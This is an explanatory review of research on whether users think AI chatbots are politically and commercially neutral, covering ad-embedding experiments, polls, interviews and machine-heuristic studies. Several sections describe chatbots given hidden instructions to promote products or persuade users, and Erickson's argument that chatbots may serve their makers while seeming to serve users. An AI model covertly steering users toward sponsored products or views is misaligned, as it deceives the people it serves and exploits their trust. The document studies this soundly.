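# What users believe about the neutrality and motives of AI chatbots: surveys and experiments

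## What the studies measure and how

When people ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for facts, advice or recommendations, the answers don't show why they name one company and leave out another. Studies examine whose interests users think shape these answers, and test whether users notice when a seller or a political side has influenced an answer.

A student who asks a chatbot for a one-week exam study plan might get a plan that recommends a course on Coursera, a company that sells online courses. The student has to guess whether the chatbot named Coursera because the course is good, because the name appears often in its training text, or because Coursera paid or has some other arrangement with the chatbot's maker. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to mention a chosen product favourably.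 The tasks included making a study plan. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but "never felt it was sponsored", and supposed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

An embedded ad is paid promotion written into the chatbot's answer. ChatGPT's own ads are separate from the answer and, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), may appear below responses for some users. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) argues that this separation helps users tell the ad from the answer even when the ad is unlabeled.

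### Four presumptions

A presumption is what a user takes for granted until something gives reason to doubt it. The student probably relies on several without having thought about any of them. The studies can test four:

- The answer favours no political side.
- Nobody paid for the recommendation.
- The chatbot serves the user, and not its maker or a seller.
- If a commercial interest were at work, the user would hear about it.

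Studies need to test political and commercial neutrality separately, because a person may well think that a chatbot leans left and still trust its advice on which mattress to buy. In both cases the concern is steering, which means moving a user towards a view or a product through the wording, order or selection of information in an answer.

Whom a chatbot serves is a broader question than whether anyone paid, because a maker could set up its chatbot to recommend the maker's own products, or to keep people talking, without any money from advertisers. Erickson calls the general problem the "fake friend dilemma", in which users think the chatbot acts in their best interest when it serves other goals. Erickson's paper makes an argument and reports no measurements. Its examples, including a chatbot that suggests vodka to a depressed user, are ChatGPT outputs that Erickson obtained with prompts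 written for the purpose.

Even users who are cynical about technology companies can assume that someone would disclose a commercial interest, and so take a missing "Sponsored" label as evidence that nobody paid. If so, an unlabelled embedded ad would work best on people who know that ads exist and expect them to be labelled.

### Polls, interviews and experiments

A poll asks a large, ideally representative sample the same questions, so it can show how common an opinion is. Some respondents, however, will have formed their opinion only when asked. By interviewing twenty people, a researcher can learn what they mean by "neutral" or where their suspicions came from, but the sample is too small to show how common those views are.

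To show that something in an answer changed what people believed or did, researchers need a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so that the groups differ, on average, only in the version they see, and then compare the results. The control group gets the plain version. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version. This is important here because anyone who saw the same study plan with and without Coursera would quickly work out what the researchers were testing.

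Preregistration means that researchers file their predictions and planned analyses before they collect data, which makes it hard to present a surprise as something they expected. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. A table in the paper lists every prediction beside its result. One prediction was that people would not change their decision to keep their book or take a dollar after learning that the system had promoted certain titles. Some people in the chatbot groups did change their decision, and the table lists the prediction as not supported.

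Researchers have to hide the subject of these experiments from participants. Tang and colleagues told participants that the study was about a chatbot's "personality". They revealed what they had hidden in a debriefing at the end, explaining that the ads were simulated, that no brand had any connection with the study, and that anyone could withdraw and still receive full pay. This is good ethics, but it can slightly bias the results, because people who withdraw are left out and may be the ones whom the ads offended most. Tang and colleagues dropped 21 of their 200 recruits, a total that combines people who withdrew, rushed or never used the chatbot.

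The participants also don't represent the general public. Both teams recruited in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of Tang and colleagues' 179 participants, 173 had used ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues admitted only people who had consented to studies involving deception. Such people may be more alert to tricks than the average user. If so, the average user would notice less than participants in the experiments did.

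### Opinions about chatbots and reactions to an answer

People can distrust chatbots in general and still believe the one they are using. Tang and colleagues found something close to this. Asked a general question about advertising through chatbots, 39 participants named biased, sponsored responses as a drawback and 26 named manipulation. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o, the stronger of the study's two models, with unlabelled ads rated its answers as more credible and more helpful than those who had used it without ads. Each group had only about 30 members, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the general worries would lead one to expect lower ratings with ads, and the study found no sign of that.

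The two measurements therefore have to be interpreted separately. If a poll found that 60% of users worry about biased chatbots, it would not show how many of them would have doubted the Coursera recommendation.

### Persuasion knowledge

Consumer research offers an explanation for this gap. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to deal with them, and use this knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. For example, when a car dealer says another buyer is coming at four o'clock, a shopper with this knowledge understands what the dealer wants, recognises the line as a tactic, and discounts it.

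The shopper becomes sceptical only after realising that the dealer is trying to persuade them. Erickson infers that chatbot ads that are hard to recognise as ads could work especially well, because they don't trigger that scepticism. The student's study plan comes from a machine, which many people may take to be more objective and less self-interested than a person (psychologists call this rule of thumb the machine heuristic). A student who knows a great deal about advertising may therefore not think to apply that knowledge to the plan.

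Researchers can learn little about what a person was thinking from their choice alone. Someone who signs up for the Coursera course may have missed the ad, or may have recognized it as an ad and liked the course anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask people what they noticed, and the answers are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of users exposed to ads or steering who report noticing them. A false alarm is a report from a user who was exposed to neither. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

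In a hypothetical experiment, researchers show one group answers with embedded ads and a control group answers without them. Afterwards, 40% of the first group and 30% of the control group say they noticed advertising. Because participants were assigned at random, about 30% of the first group would presumably have said so even without ads. The 40% figure alone would therefore make people seem more watchful than they are, since the ads account for only 10 points.

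One can go a step further. If 30% would say yes regardless, only the other 70% could reveal anything about the ads, and of these the ads moved 10 out of 70:

(40 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 14%

By this estimate, about one in seven people noticed the ads, rather than two in five. The correction assumes that anyone who would have reported ads when there were none would also report them when there were some, which seems safe. A study with a detection rate of only 25% but a false alarm rate of 2% would be much better evidence that people notice ads.

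With 100 people in each group, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

In their book experiment, Salvi and colleagues made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". In two of the groups, the system placed these books first but did not otherwise promote them, and 11.7% of the people using the search page and 10.7% of those using the chatbot reported bias or promotional steering. When the researchers asked these people which books the system had favoured, an average of 24.4% of the books each person named on the search page were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The average was 37.6% with the chatbot, so a few people there may have noticed the ordering. In a third group, where the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 22.3%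 reported steering, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

Every group had sponsored books, so the experiment has no strict false-alarm rate. The rate of about 11% under mere placement is a reasonable substitute, and subtracting it from 22.3% leaves roughly 11 points attributable to the persuasion. This suggests that half of those who said yes in the persuasion group would have said yes anyway. The 80.1% on the naming test suggests that most of them had noticed actual persuasion. The two results are compatible because a suspicious person says yes in either group, and in the persuasion group can also identify real persuasion.

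### When the question creates the suspicion

Asking people whether they saw an ad suggests to them that there may have been one. *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2024) collected responses both before and after telling participants about the ads. The researchers had brand names written into answers to search queries. Participants first rated the answers and could add comments, with no mention of advertising. At this stage, 60 of 175 participants brought up ads unprompted. The researchers then disclosed the ads and asked participants to rate the answers again and list everything the text advertised. One participant could now see the advertising but "didn't realise until it was pointed out".

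For an answer to the query "What to watch?", readers listed Netflix five times, and Samsung and Disney+ three times each. The researchers may have planted all three, since they put up to three brands into answers of this type. But an answer without ads would almost certainly mention Netflix too, and readers who had just learned that the text contained ads had good reason to list it. Readers also disagreed about Maggi, a seasoning brand mentioned in a recipe. One thought it belonged there because the recipe required it, while another thought the recipe didn't need it and called it an obvious advert.

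Unprompted comments, by contrast, undercount the people who noticed, because someone who spots the odd line about Samsung but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it. The true share presumably lies between the share who comment unprompted and the share who list something when asked. The hint had little effect on people's opinion of the text. The average informativeness score for GPT-4's answers to general queries went from 5.0 to 4.9 on a six-point scale.

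Research on persuasion knowledge helps explain why questions have this effect. According to the online notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a motive to persuade depends on how readily that motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have free. A survey question about ads brings the motive to mind and gives people time to think about it, while the student in a hurry to start revising has neither the prompt nor the time.

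Researchers usually try to avoid prompting a suspicion by asking about it later in the questionnaire. Tang and colleagues collected ratings of the chatbot before they raised the subject of advertising, and participants mostly expressed negative views of the ads after that point. An earlier open question did ask whether people had noticed any "sponsored" buttons, but they had already given their ratings. This approach is harder to use in a poll on whether chatbots are biased, because the question itself names the suspicion. Pollsters can ask an open question first, or give each half of the sample a different wording and compare the answers.

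## Polls and interviews on whether chatbots are neutral

Pollsters often ask people whether they use chatbots and whether they trust them, but seldom whether they think chatbots are neutral. The polling company Verasight did ask, in a survey of 1,000 US adults on 25–30 June 2025. According to Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, respondents had to say whether they would describe generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.ai as examples, as a "neutral" tool. They could choose one of three answers:

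- Yes, generative AI is neutral, and "it all depends on how it is used". (35.4%)
- "No, it is not neutral." Independent of its use, generative AI "comes with a set of assumptions that do not make it neutral". (38.7%)
- "I am unsure." (25.9%)

The 3.3-point lead for "no" is within the margin of error, which is roughly 6 points for the gap between the two shares and 3.8 points for each share.

The bigger problem is the word "tool", because people who call a technology neutral usually mean that its effects depend on who uses it and what for. Verasight's "yes" option spells out that meaning. A respondent who thinks a company could use its chatbot to sell products can therefore choose "yes", and so can one who thinks ChatGPT slants its answers whenever the question is slanted. Someone who finds the answers even-handed, but knows that the training text came mostly from certain countries, might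 well choose "no". Both groups probably include people who think chatbot answers are impartial and people who don't, and the poll can't separate them. It also doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of politics or products.

The 26% who were unsure may be the most useful finding here, because they chose neither of the two opinions Verasight offered. Some of them may have found the question confusing, which would be reasonable.

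### Accuracy and bias in one question

A year later another polling firm, Noble Predictive Insights, surveyed 2,585 US voters for the news site The Center Square. The site's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events (29% "not very much" and 28% "not at all").

This question mentions bias but combines it with accuracy. A voter who thinks chatbots make things up without favouring either party would answer "not very much", and so would a voter who thinks their facts are right but their choice of facts leans left. The 57% could consist almost entirely of either kind of voter.

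The trusting answers are easier to interpret. Someone who trusts AI to be accurate and unbiased presumably thinks it is unbiased, so the share who trust it is a minimum for the share who consider it politically neutral. The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trust AI "a great deal", but that label is almost certainly wrong. Only 43% of the whole sample did not express distrust, so figures this high would leave hardly anyone with a milder form of trust. The figures probably combine both levels of trust. They average about 35% across the three groups, which would mean that at least a third of voters regard AI as politically neutral. It is unknown how many of the 57% who expressed distrust also consider it neutral.

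Doubts about accuracy are certainly common enough to explain much of the distrust. The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, asked about accuracy alone in August 2026. As Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports, 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots said that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. (The match with Noble's 57% is a coincidence.)

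Voters also rate AI as less accurate than sources with an obvious motive. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about political candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), published by a newsletter that worked with the firm on the poll, reports that 36% chose the candidates and 14% chose AI tools. Another 14% rated the two equally accurate, and 36% said neither was accurate.

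Candidates want votes, so they have a reason to shade the truth. If voters generally believed that machines are more objective than people with a stake in the outcome, AI should have done better in this poll. But candidates also know their own positions better than anyone, and respondents may have taken "accurate" to mean well informed rather than unbiased. The poll is therefore weak evidence against the machine heuristic.

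### What Pew asked in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026, using large samples drawn at random from postal addresses. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists the questions Pew released from a February survey of 5,119 adults. People reported how often they use chatbots, how much they enjoy them, and whether chatbots make them more creative, productive or informed. None of the released questions is about bias, fairness or whose interests a chatbot serves.

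Pew's health survey in June has the same gap. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 95% of those who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful. The survey also covered how comfortable they feel sharing personal health details. A person can find the information helpful and feel comfortable sharing details without ever having considered whether a drug company might influence the answer.

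Pew came closest to asking about motives in its February survey, when it asked how much confidence adults had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Of those surveyed, 59% had "not too much" or none, and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier. "Responsibly" could refer to jobs, privacy or safety as easily as to honest answers. Still, most Americans evidently don't assume that AI companies mean well.

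In the same survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots. Since 59% lacked confidence in the companies that make them, at least 8% of adults must both use chatbots and lack that confidence, and the real overlap is surely much larger. These users may distrust the companies but still assume the answers are unbiased, or they may discount every answer a little. Pew's questions can't distinguish the two.

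### Users and non-users

The broadest figures from outside the United States come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford that surveys people in dozens of countries each year. It too measured trust rather than perceived bias. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. The share is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

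These three percentages fit together only if "users" make up about a tenth of the sample:

0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17 ≈ 20

Far more people than that use chatbots for any purpose. In six countries that the Institute surveyed in 2025, 34% of people used generative AI every week. The "users" in the 2026 comparison must therefore be people who get news from chatbots, and the "non-users" must include many who use ChatGPT for recipes or spreadsheets. So the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems on whether people who use chatbots in general tend to trust them more.

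From the same figures one can work out roughly how 100 typical respondents would divide:

| | Use chatbots for news | Don't use them for news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust news from chatbots | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Don't say they trust it | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

People who trust news from chatbots are more likely than others to get news from them. Still, three quarters of those who trust it don't get any news that way, and more than half of those who do get news from chatbots don't say they trust it.

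The Reuters Institute argues that trust drives use. People who trust chatbots are several times more likely to get news from them: in the table, 5 of the 20 who trust them do so, against 6 of the other 80. Countries with more trust also have more use, and this correlation is much stronger for chatbots than for social media. The Institute's explanation is that people come across news on social media while doing something else, but they have to choose to ask a chatbot for it and would rarely do so if they expected a bad answer.

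That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if use led to trust. A person who asks a chatbot about the news every morning and never catches an error will come to trust it, and countries where more people do this will report more trust. One American in a set of interviews described below had a similar experience with Google's chatbot. This person first tested it for money, found it "so much work for so little money", and was later won over by how much more it offered than a news search.

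People who are disappointed with chatbots also tend to stop using them, which would raise average trust among the remaining users even if nobody changed their mind. This is presumably part of the reason 95% of health users find chatbots helpful.

Answers from Americans who don't use chatbots give some support to the Institute's view. In Pew's February survey, 45% of them said that not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason they don't use them, and 30% called it a minor one. However, more of them named lack of interest (60%) or worries about their personal information (54%) as a major reason. Some may also have given these reasons when they had simply never got round to trying a chatbot.

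General enthusiasm for AI could explain both trust in chatbots and use of them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. But among younger people, heavier use and greater trust can go with a gloomier view of the technology. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% compared with 28%), yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. In Noble's poll, the young were still a little less distrustful of AI's political information than the old (54% compared with 64%).

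My guess would be no better than anyone's on the size of each effect, and surveys taken at a single moment can't settle it.

Researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using chatbots, or encourage a random group of non-users to start and compare them with the rest.

### Chatbots as referees

The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. It is indirect evidence that these users think chatbots are less partial than the sources they ask about, since asking would otherwise make little sense.

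*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, 8% were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the results, adds that 71% of these users had used chatbots to check whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. Lee concludes that voters are starting to use chatbots to judge other sources.

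The 8% amount to only about 420 people, so the 71% could be off by about 5 points. People who ask a chatbot about a rumour also may not accept its answer. Some may check elsewhere too, and the Reuters Institute's 33% may include people who ask out of curiosity. The behaviour suggests only that these users think a chatbot is impartial enough to be worth consulting.

### Regular users in the United States and India

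In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hour-long sessions. Interviewees talked about their news habits for 10 to 15 minutes, then shared their screens and thought aloud while using a chatbot of their choice. They ended by going through some of their past chats. The researchers could therefore compare what people said with what they did.

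Some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, while others considered chatbots less biased than the alternatives, and neither group knew much about how chatbots work. When interviewees called chatbots unbiased, they were often comparing them with television. Interviewees were generally harsh about the news media. Those in India complained of bias, commercial interests and sensationalism, and those in the United States raised similar complaints along party lines.

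Interviewees who thought chatbots were neutral gave two reasons. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't be biased, which is nearly a textbook statement of the machine heuristic. The more common reason was that chatbots draw on many sources. Many of the Indian interviewees regarded them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to avoid the "one-sided opinions" of officials and news channels. Several Americans also thought chatbots were unbiased because they combine outlets with different views. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), respondents who trusted AI answers also mentioned the vast amount of information that AI brings together.

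The second reason is better, because an answer based on ten outlets is probably less lopsided than an answer based on one. But a chatbot still has to choose its sources, as a library has to choose its books. It could also draw on ten outlets and take most of its answer from two, or list ten laptops and describe one more favorably than the rest. Only one of the 53 interviewees, an American, raised the question of weighting. This person wondered whether an answer might be 70% Fox News, and thought of asking for an even split with CNN next time.

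Commercial motives came up even less. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues mention "at least one" interviewee who called chatbots a "black box" and feared that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. Most interviewees liked the clean layout, which had none of the ads and paywalls found on news sites. Users may well presume that nobody has paid for anything on a page without visible ads, although the interviewers didn't test this.

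Some interviewees held views that would be hard to record in a poll. One Indian interviewee trusted chatbots to give a more balanced picture than a single journalist could, but had caught them inventing facts about legal cases. This person would have no good answer to Noble's question about "accurate and unbiased" information. The American who was won over by Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, described its headlines as "pretty unbiased, unlike certain news channels". They also wished for an app "so unbiased that I knew I could trust it", and felt obliged to be sceptical of every source. A pollster could count this person as a believer or a sceptic, depending on the wording of the question.

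Another Indian interviewee told ChatGPT to be "blunt" and "unbiased". That instruction makes sense only if the chatbot might otherwise be diplomatic or slanted and can stop when told to. The interviewee was one of the few who regularly opened the linked articles and compared them with the answer.

### Links as proof of accuracy

Most interviewees in both countries took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They opened the list of sources or hovered over a link, recognised a respectable name, and read on, assuming that the answer reflected the source faithfully. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

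Researchers at Northwestern University found similar views among 20 people who use AI to find news. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports researcher Nick Hagar's preview of the study. All 20 preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described it as more convenient and less biased. They scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Some described a "transitive property", in which trust in CNN carries over to an AI answer that cites it.

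For that to work, the answer has to match what CNN reported, and it often doesn't. In tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, chatbots misattributed quotations and made up links. Even with accurate links, a chatbot could favour one side by citing only the articles from respected outlets that support it, and a user who checked every link would find nothing wrong.

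In surveys, users report checking sources somewhat more often. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so this is roughly four in ten of those users. The Institute acknowledges that people tend to overstate such habits, and the CNTI researchers, who watched people at their screens, saw few of them follow links to check an answer. Chatbot users who click are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Links may therefore reassure most users and help a skeptical minority check answers.

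The interviewees checked answers mainly when the stakes were high or when something felt off. Relying on that feeling is a poor way to catch bias, because a slant that agrees with the user's own views won't feel off. A common check was to ask a second chatbot the same question. This might well expose a promotion that one company had paid for, but it would be less likely to expose a political lean that both chatbots had picked up from similar training text.

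### The limits of 73 interviews

Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues recruited for variety and generally reported any theme raised by at least three people in one country. The phrase "many Indian interviewees" therefore can't be converted into a percentage of Indians, or even of Indian chatbot users. Of the 26 people interviewed in India, 25 had a university degree, and 16 of the 27 interviewed in the United States had a bachelor's degree or higher.

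If the 53 interviewees had been a random sample and exactly one had worried about covert promotion, the true share of worried users could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the interviews were about news, so some people may have worried about hidden advertising but had no occasion to mention it.

The Northwestern result was more one-sided, at 20 out of 20, but the participants already used AI to find news, so one would expect them to prefer it to publishers' websites. In a random sample, that result would imply that at least 83% of the population agreed, but this sample left out people who had tried AI for news and stopped. The CNTI study also selected regular users, which is one reason its interviewees sound much warmer about chatbots than the public does in the polls.

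The CNTI researchers also say that their own fondness for journalism may have influenced the interviews. An interviewee who sensed this fondness might defend newspapers out of politeness, or take extra care to explain why they prefer a chatbot.

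## Experiments on whether people think machines have motives

One of the Americans in the CNTI interviews thought chatbots were unbiased because they have no opinions. A chatbot also can't profit from recommending Coursera, but its maker and Coursera might. A user can therefore have separate beliefs about the aims of the chatbot, its maker and an advertiser, and can be right that the chatbot has no aims of its own but wrong about the other two.

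Researchers have mostly tested beliefs about the machine. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams compared people's reactions to a machine and to a person doing the same job. Most participants only read a paragraph about an algorithm, so these experiments show what people thought about machines in general before chatbots became common.

### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University and his former student Jinyoung Kim tested the machine heuristic in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). Their version of the heuristic, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans, is broader than a belief that machines are objective. In their experiment, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine or a human travel agent. Those who used the machine were more likely to reveal their credit card information.

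If the heuristic caused this, the machine's advantage should have appeared mainly among people who already believed in the heuristic, and it did. Strong believers were more likely than weak believers to give the machine their card details, but the two groups were similarly likely to give them to the human agent, so believers weren't simply more careless with their cards. But the researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, so believers may have been more comfortable with computers in general.

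A traveller who hands over a card number trusts the agent not to steal it or pass it on, which is different from trusting the agent to recommend the best flight. According to Penn State, Sundar also warned that the people who develop and run such machines could exploit users' faith in them to extract personal information.

### Bad offers from an AI

People judge an offer partly by what they think the seller's motives are. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared reactions to offers from AI agents and human agents. The cases included concert tickets and rideshare prices, according to WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to buy and more satisfied if it came from an AI. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably if it came from a human.

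The researchers attribute this to people seeing weaker intentions behind an AI's offer. A person who triples a price seems greedy and one who cuts it seems generous, but software doesn't seem to be either. In line with this, people responded better to a good offer from a service robot with a humanlike face and body than to one from a more machinelike AI.

Garvey and colleagues illustrate the finding with an Uber customer who rides downtown and then finds that the return trip costs three times as much. Uber benefits from the higher fare, even though its software does not. Customers who get such an offer from an AI are nevertheless more willing to use Uber again than those who get it from a person. The researchers call this a consumer "blind spot".

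However, a rider could know that Uber wants the money and still assume that software charges everyone by the same formula, whereas a human agent might have singled them out. To tell whether riders are mistaken about Uber or are making this assumption about software, researchers would have to ask them what they thought Uber wanted.

### Discrimination by an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, used a case where the harm is the same whether an algorithm or a person causes it. Participants read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced this to the first stage of hiring, where either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources (HR) specialist systematically rated women lower than men.

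In their first experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 230 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the algorithm's prejudiced motivation at 54 and the specialist's at 72. They also rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25, although both had done exactly the same thing.

The difference in prejudice scores has a Cohen's d of 0.69, which means the gap between the two groups' averages is 0.69 times the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the specialist would give the higher prejudice score about 69% of the time.

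Still, 54 is well above zero, and the researchers note that people don't seem to regard algorithms as incapable of prejudice. Some of the score may come from the wording, because participants rated statements about the algorithm, SigmaEvalu8, such as "SigmaEvalu8 is sexist." Someone could agree with that and mean only that its ratings were unfair to women. Agreeing that it "dislikes women" is harder to explain this way, but the researchers averaged the answers, so the score doesn't separate the two.

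In a second experiment with 770 participants, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist (d = 0.42). The researchers had first recruited 240 people, found no significant difference in outrage, and then enlarged the sample, which makes a false positive more likely. But they preregistered the addition, and the effect appeared in five further studies. In the largest of these, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, the effect was smaller (d = 0.26). I would trust that figure more than the others as a guide to the general public.

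Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and their weaker outrage at the algorithm. They rated their own knowledge, so the result may partly reflect confidence. But a good understanding of software could easily have the same effect, since engineers know that code has no feelings about people.

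Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged because they see less prejudice. One of their experiments, with 737 participants, fits this poorly. They told some participants that the algorithm was like a human with its own tastes, and others that it was a tool that computes information. The humanlike description raised the perceived prejudice score from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. People may have seen a motive in the humanlike algorithm and still found other reasons to excuse it.

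### Impartial, but not always welcome

People can think a machine is impartial and still not want it to judge them. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) describes an experiment in which 118 people were told about two companies to which they had supposedly applied for a job. An HR manager would make the decision at one company, and an AI would make it at the other. On a scale from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would be more impartial), the average rating was +4.2, but 77% of participants preferred the human.

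Many evidently didn't want an impartial decision. They thought they had a better chance with the manager, and one explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm".

The researchers then varied whom the human would favour. In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI and a biased human for decisions on hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans:

| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
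|---|---|---|
| It would favour them | 63% | 37% |
| It could go either way | 37% | 63% |
| It would count against them | 19% | 81% |

Participants read that the computer program had no demographic preferences, so these choices show how much people value impartiality when they are assured of it. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined applying for a retail management job without being given this assurance. Some read that their industry respected them and others that it looked down on them. Among those looked down on, 41% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19% of those respected, so most people in both groups chose the human.

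People also resist algorithms outside hiring. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) list studies in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions, hesitated to use them for tasks that seemed subjective, and felt more uncomfortable with service robots than with human staff. People can react in these ways without suspecting that the machine is serving its own interests. A patient, for example, may think that software will miss something a doctor would see.

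More recent results suggest that people's view of an AI's ethics depends on the job it is given. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results at a clothing company that might profit from using questionable suppliers. On a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI), the average was 34 when the job was to decide what counted as fair treatment of workers, and 47 when it was only to enforce rules the company had already adopted. The second average is close to the midpoint, so people accepted the AI as an enforcer without clearly preferring it.

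When the researchers asked for reasons, 35% of those who had considered the enforcement job cited the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who had considered the other job. Participants answered in their own words, which makes the figures more convincing than if they had agreed with a ready-made statement. However, they had just read that the company had a financial incentive to cheat, so they were already thinking about selfish motives.

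This means that a chatbot user can be averse to algorithms and still rely on the machine heuristic. Someone might refuse to let an AI decide on their loan, partly because they can't persuade it with charm, and then ask ChatGPT which bank to apply to because they think it has nothing to sell.

### The company behind the machine

People who believe that a machine has no selfish aims may still think that someone else's aims shape its answers. Claudy and colleagues didn't examine attitudes towards the people who calibrate an AI, but they suggest that trust in an AI's impartiality may depend on trust in those people. A few researchers have come closer to testing this.

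Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech itself before and after 458 participants learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, people were angrier at the company if it screened applicants with an algorithm rather than a human (24 against 11 on the 100-point scale). Afterward, outrage had risen by 41 points to 65 with the algorithm and by 49 points to 60 with the human, and the difference between these final scores could be due to chance. The smaller rise could mean that people blamed the company slightly less for an algorithm's bias, but they still ended up at least as angry at the company when it used an algorithm.

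In another experiment, participants who compared two discriminating companies judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly than the one that used a human (54 against 60). A further experiment found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm. Using an algorithm therefore reduced people's blame of the company but didn't come close to eliminating it.

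People also take the maker into account if someone tells them about it. Bigman and colleagues asked 783 people in the United States and Canada to imagine that Amazon's hiring system had penalised women's résumés. Some read that the software came from a firm known as hostile to women, others that it came from a firm founded and run by women with equal pay. The scores are on a seven-point scale:

| Who penalised women | Prejudiced motivation | Outrage |
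|---|---|---|
| A human HR specialist | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| An algorithm from the hostile firm | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| An algorithm from an undescribed maker | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| An algorithm from the women-friendly firm | 3.8 | 5.0 |

When the maker was hostile, participants judged the algorithm as harshly as the human. The researchers acknowledge that dislike of a sexist firm may have coloured everything participants read about it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't connect a machine to its makers. Chatbot users who never think about the maker may lack a reason to. The group that knew nothing about the maker doesn't help settle this, because its prejudice score was closer to the friendly firm's and its outrage score to the hostile firm's.

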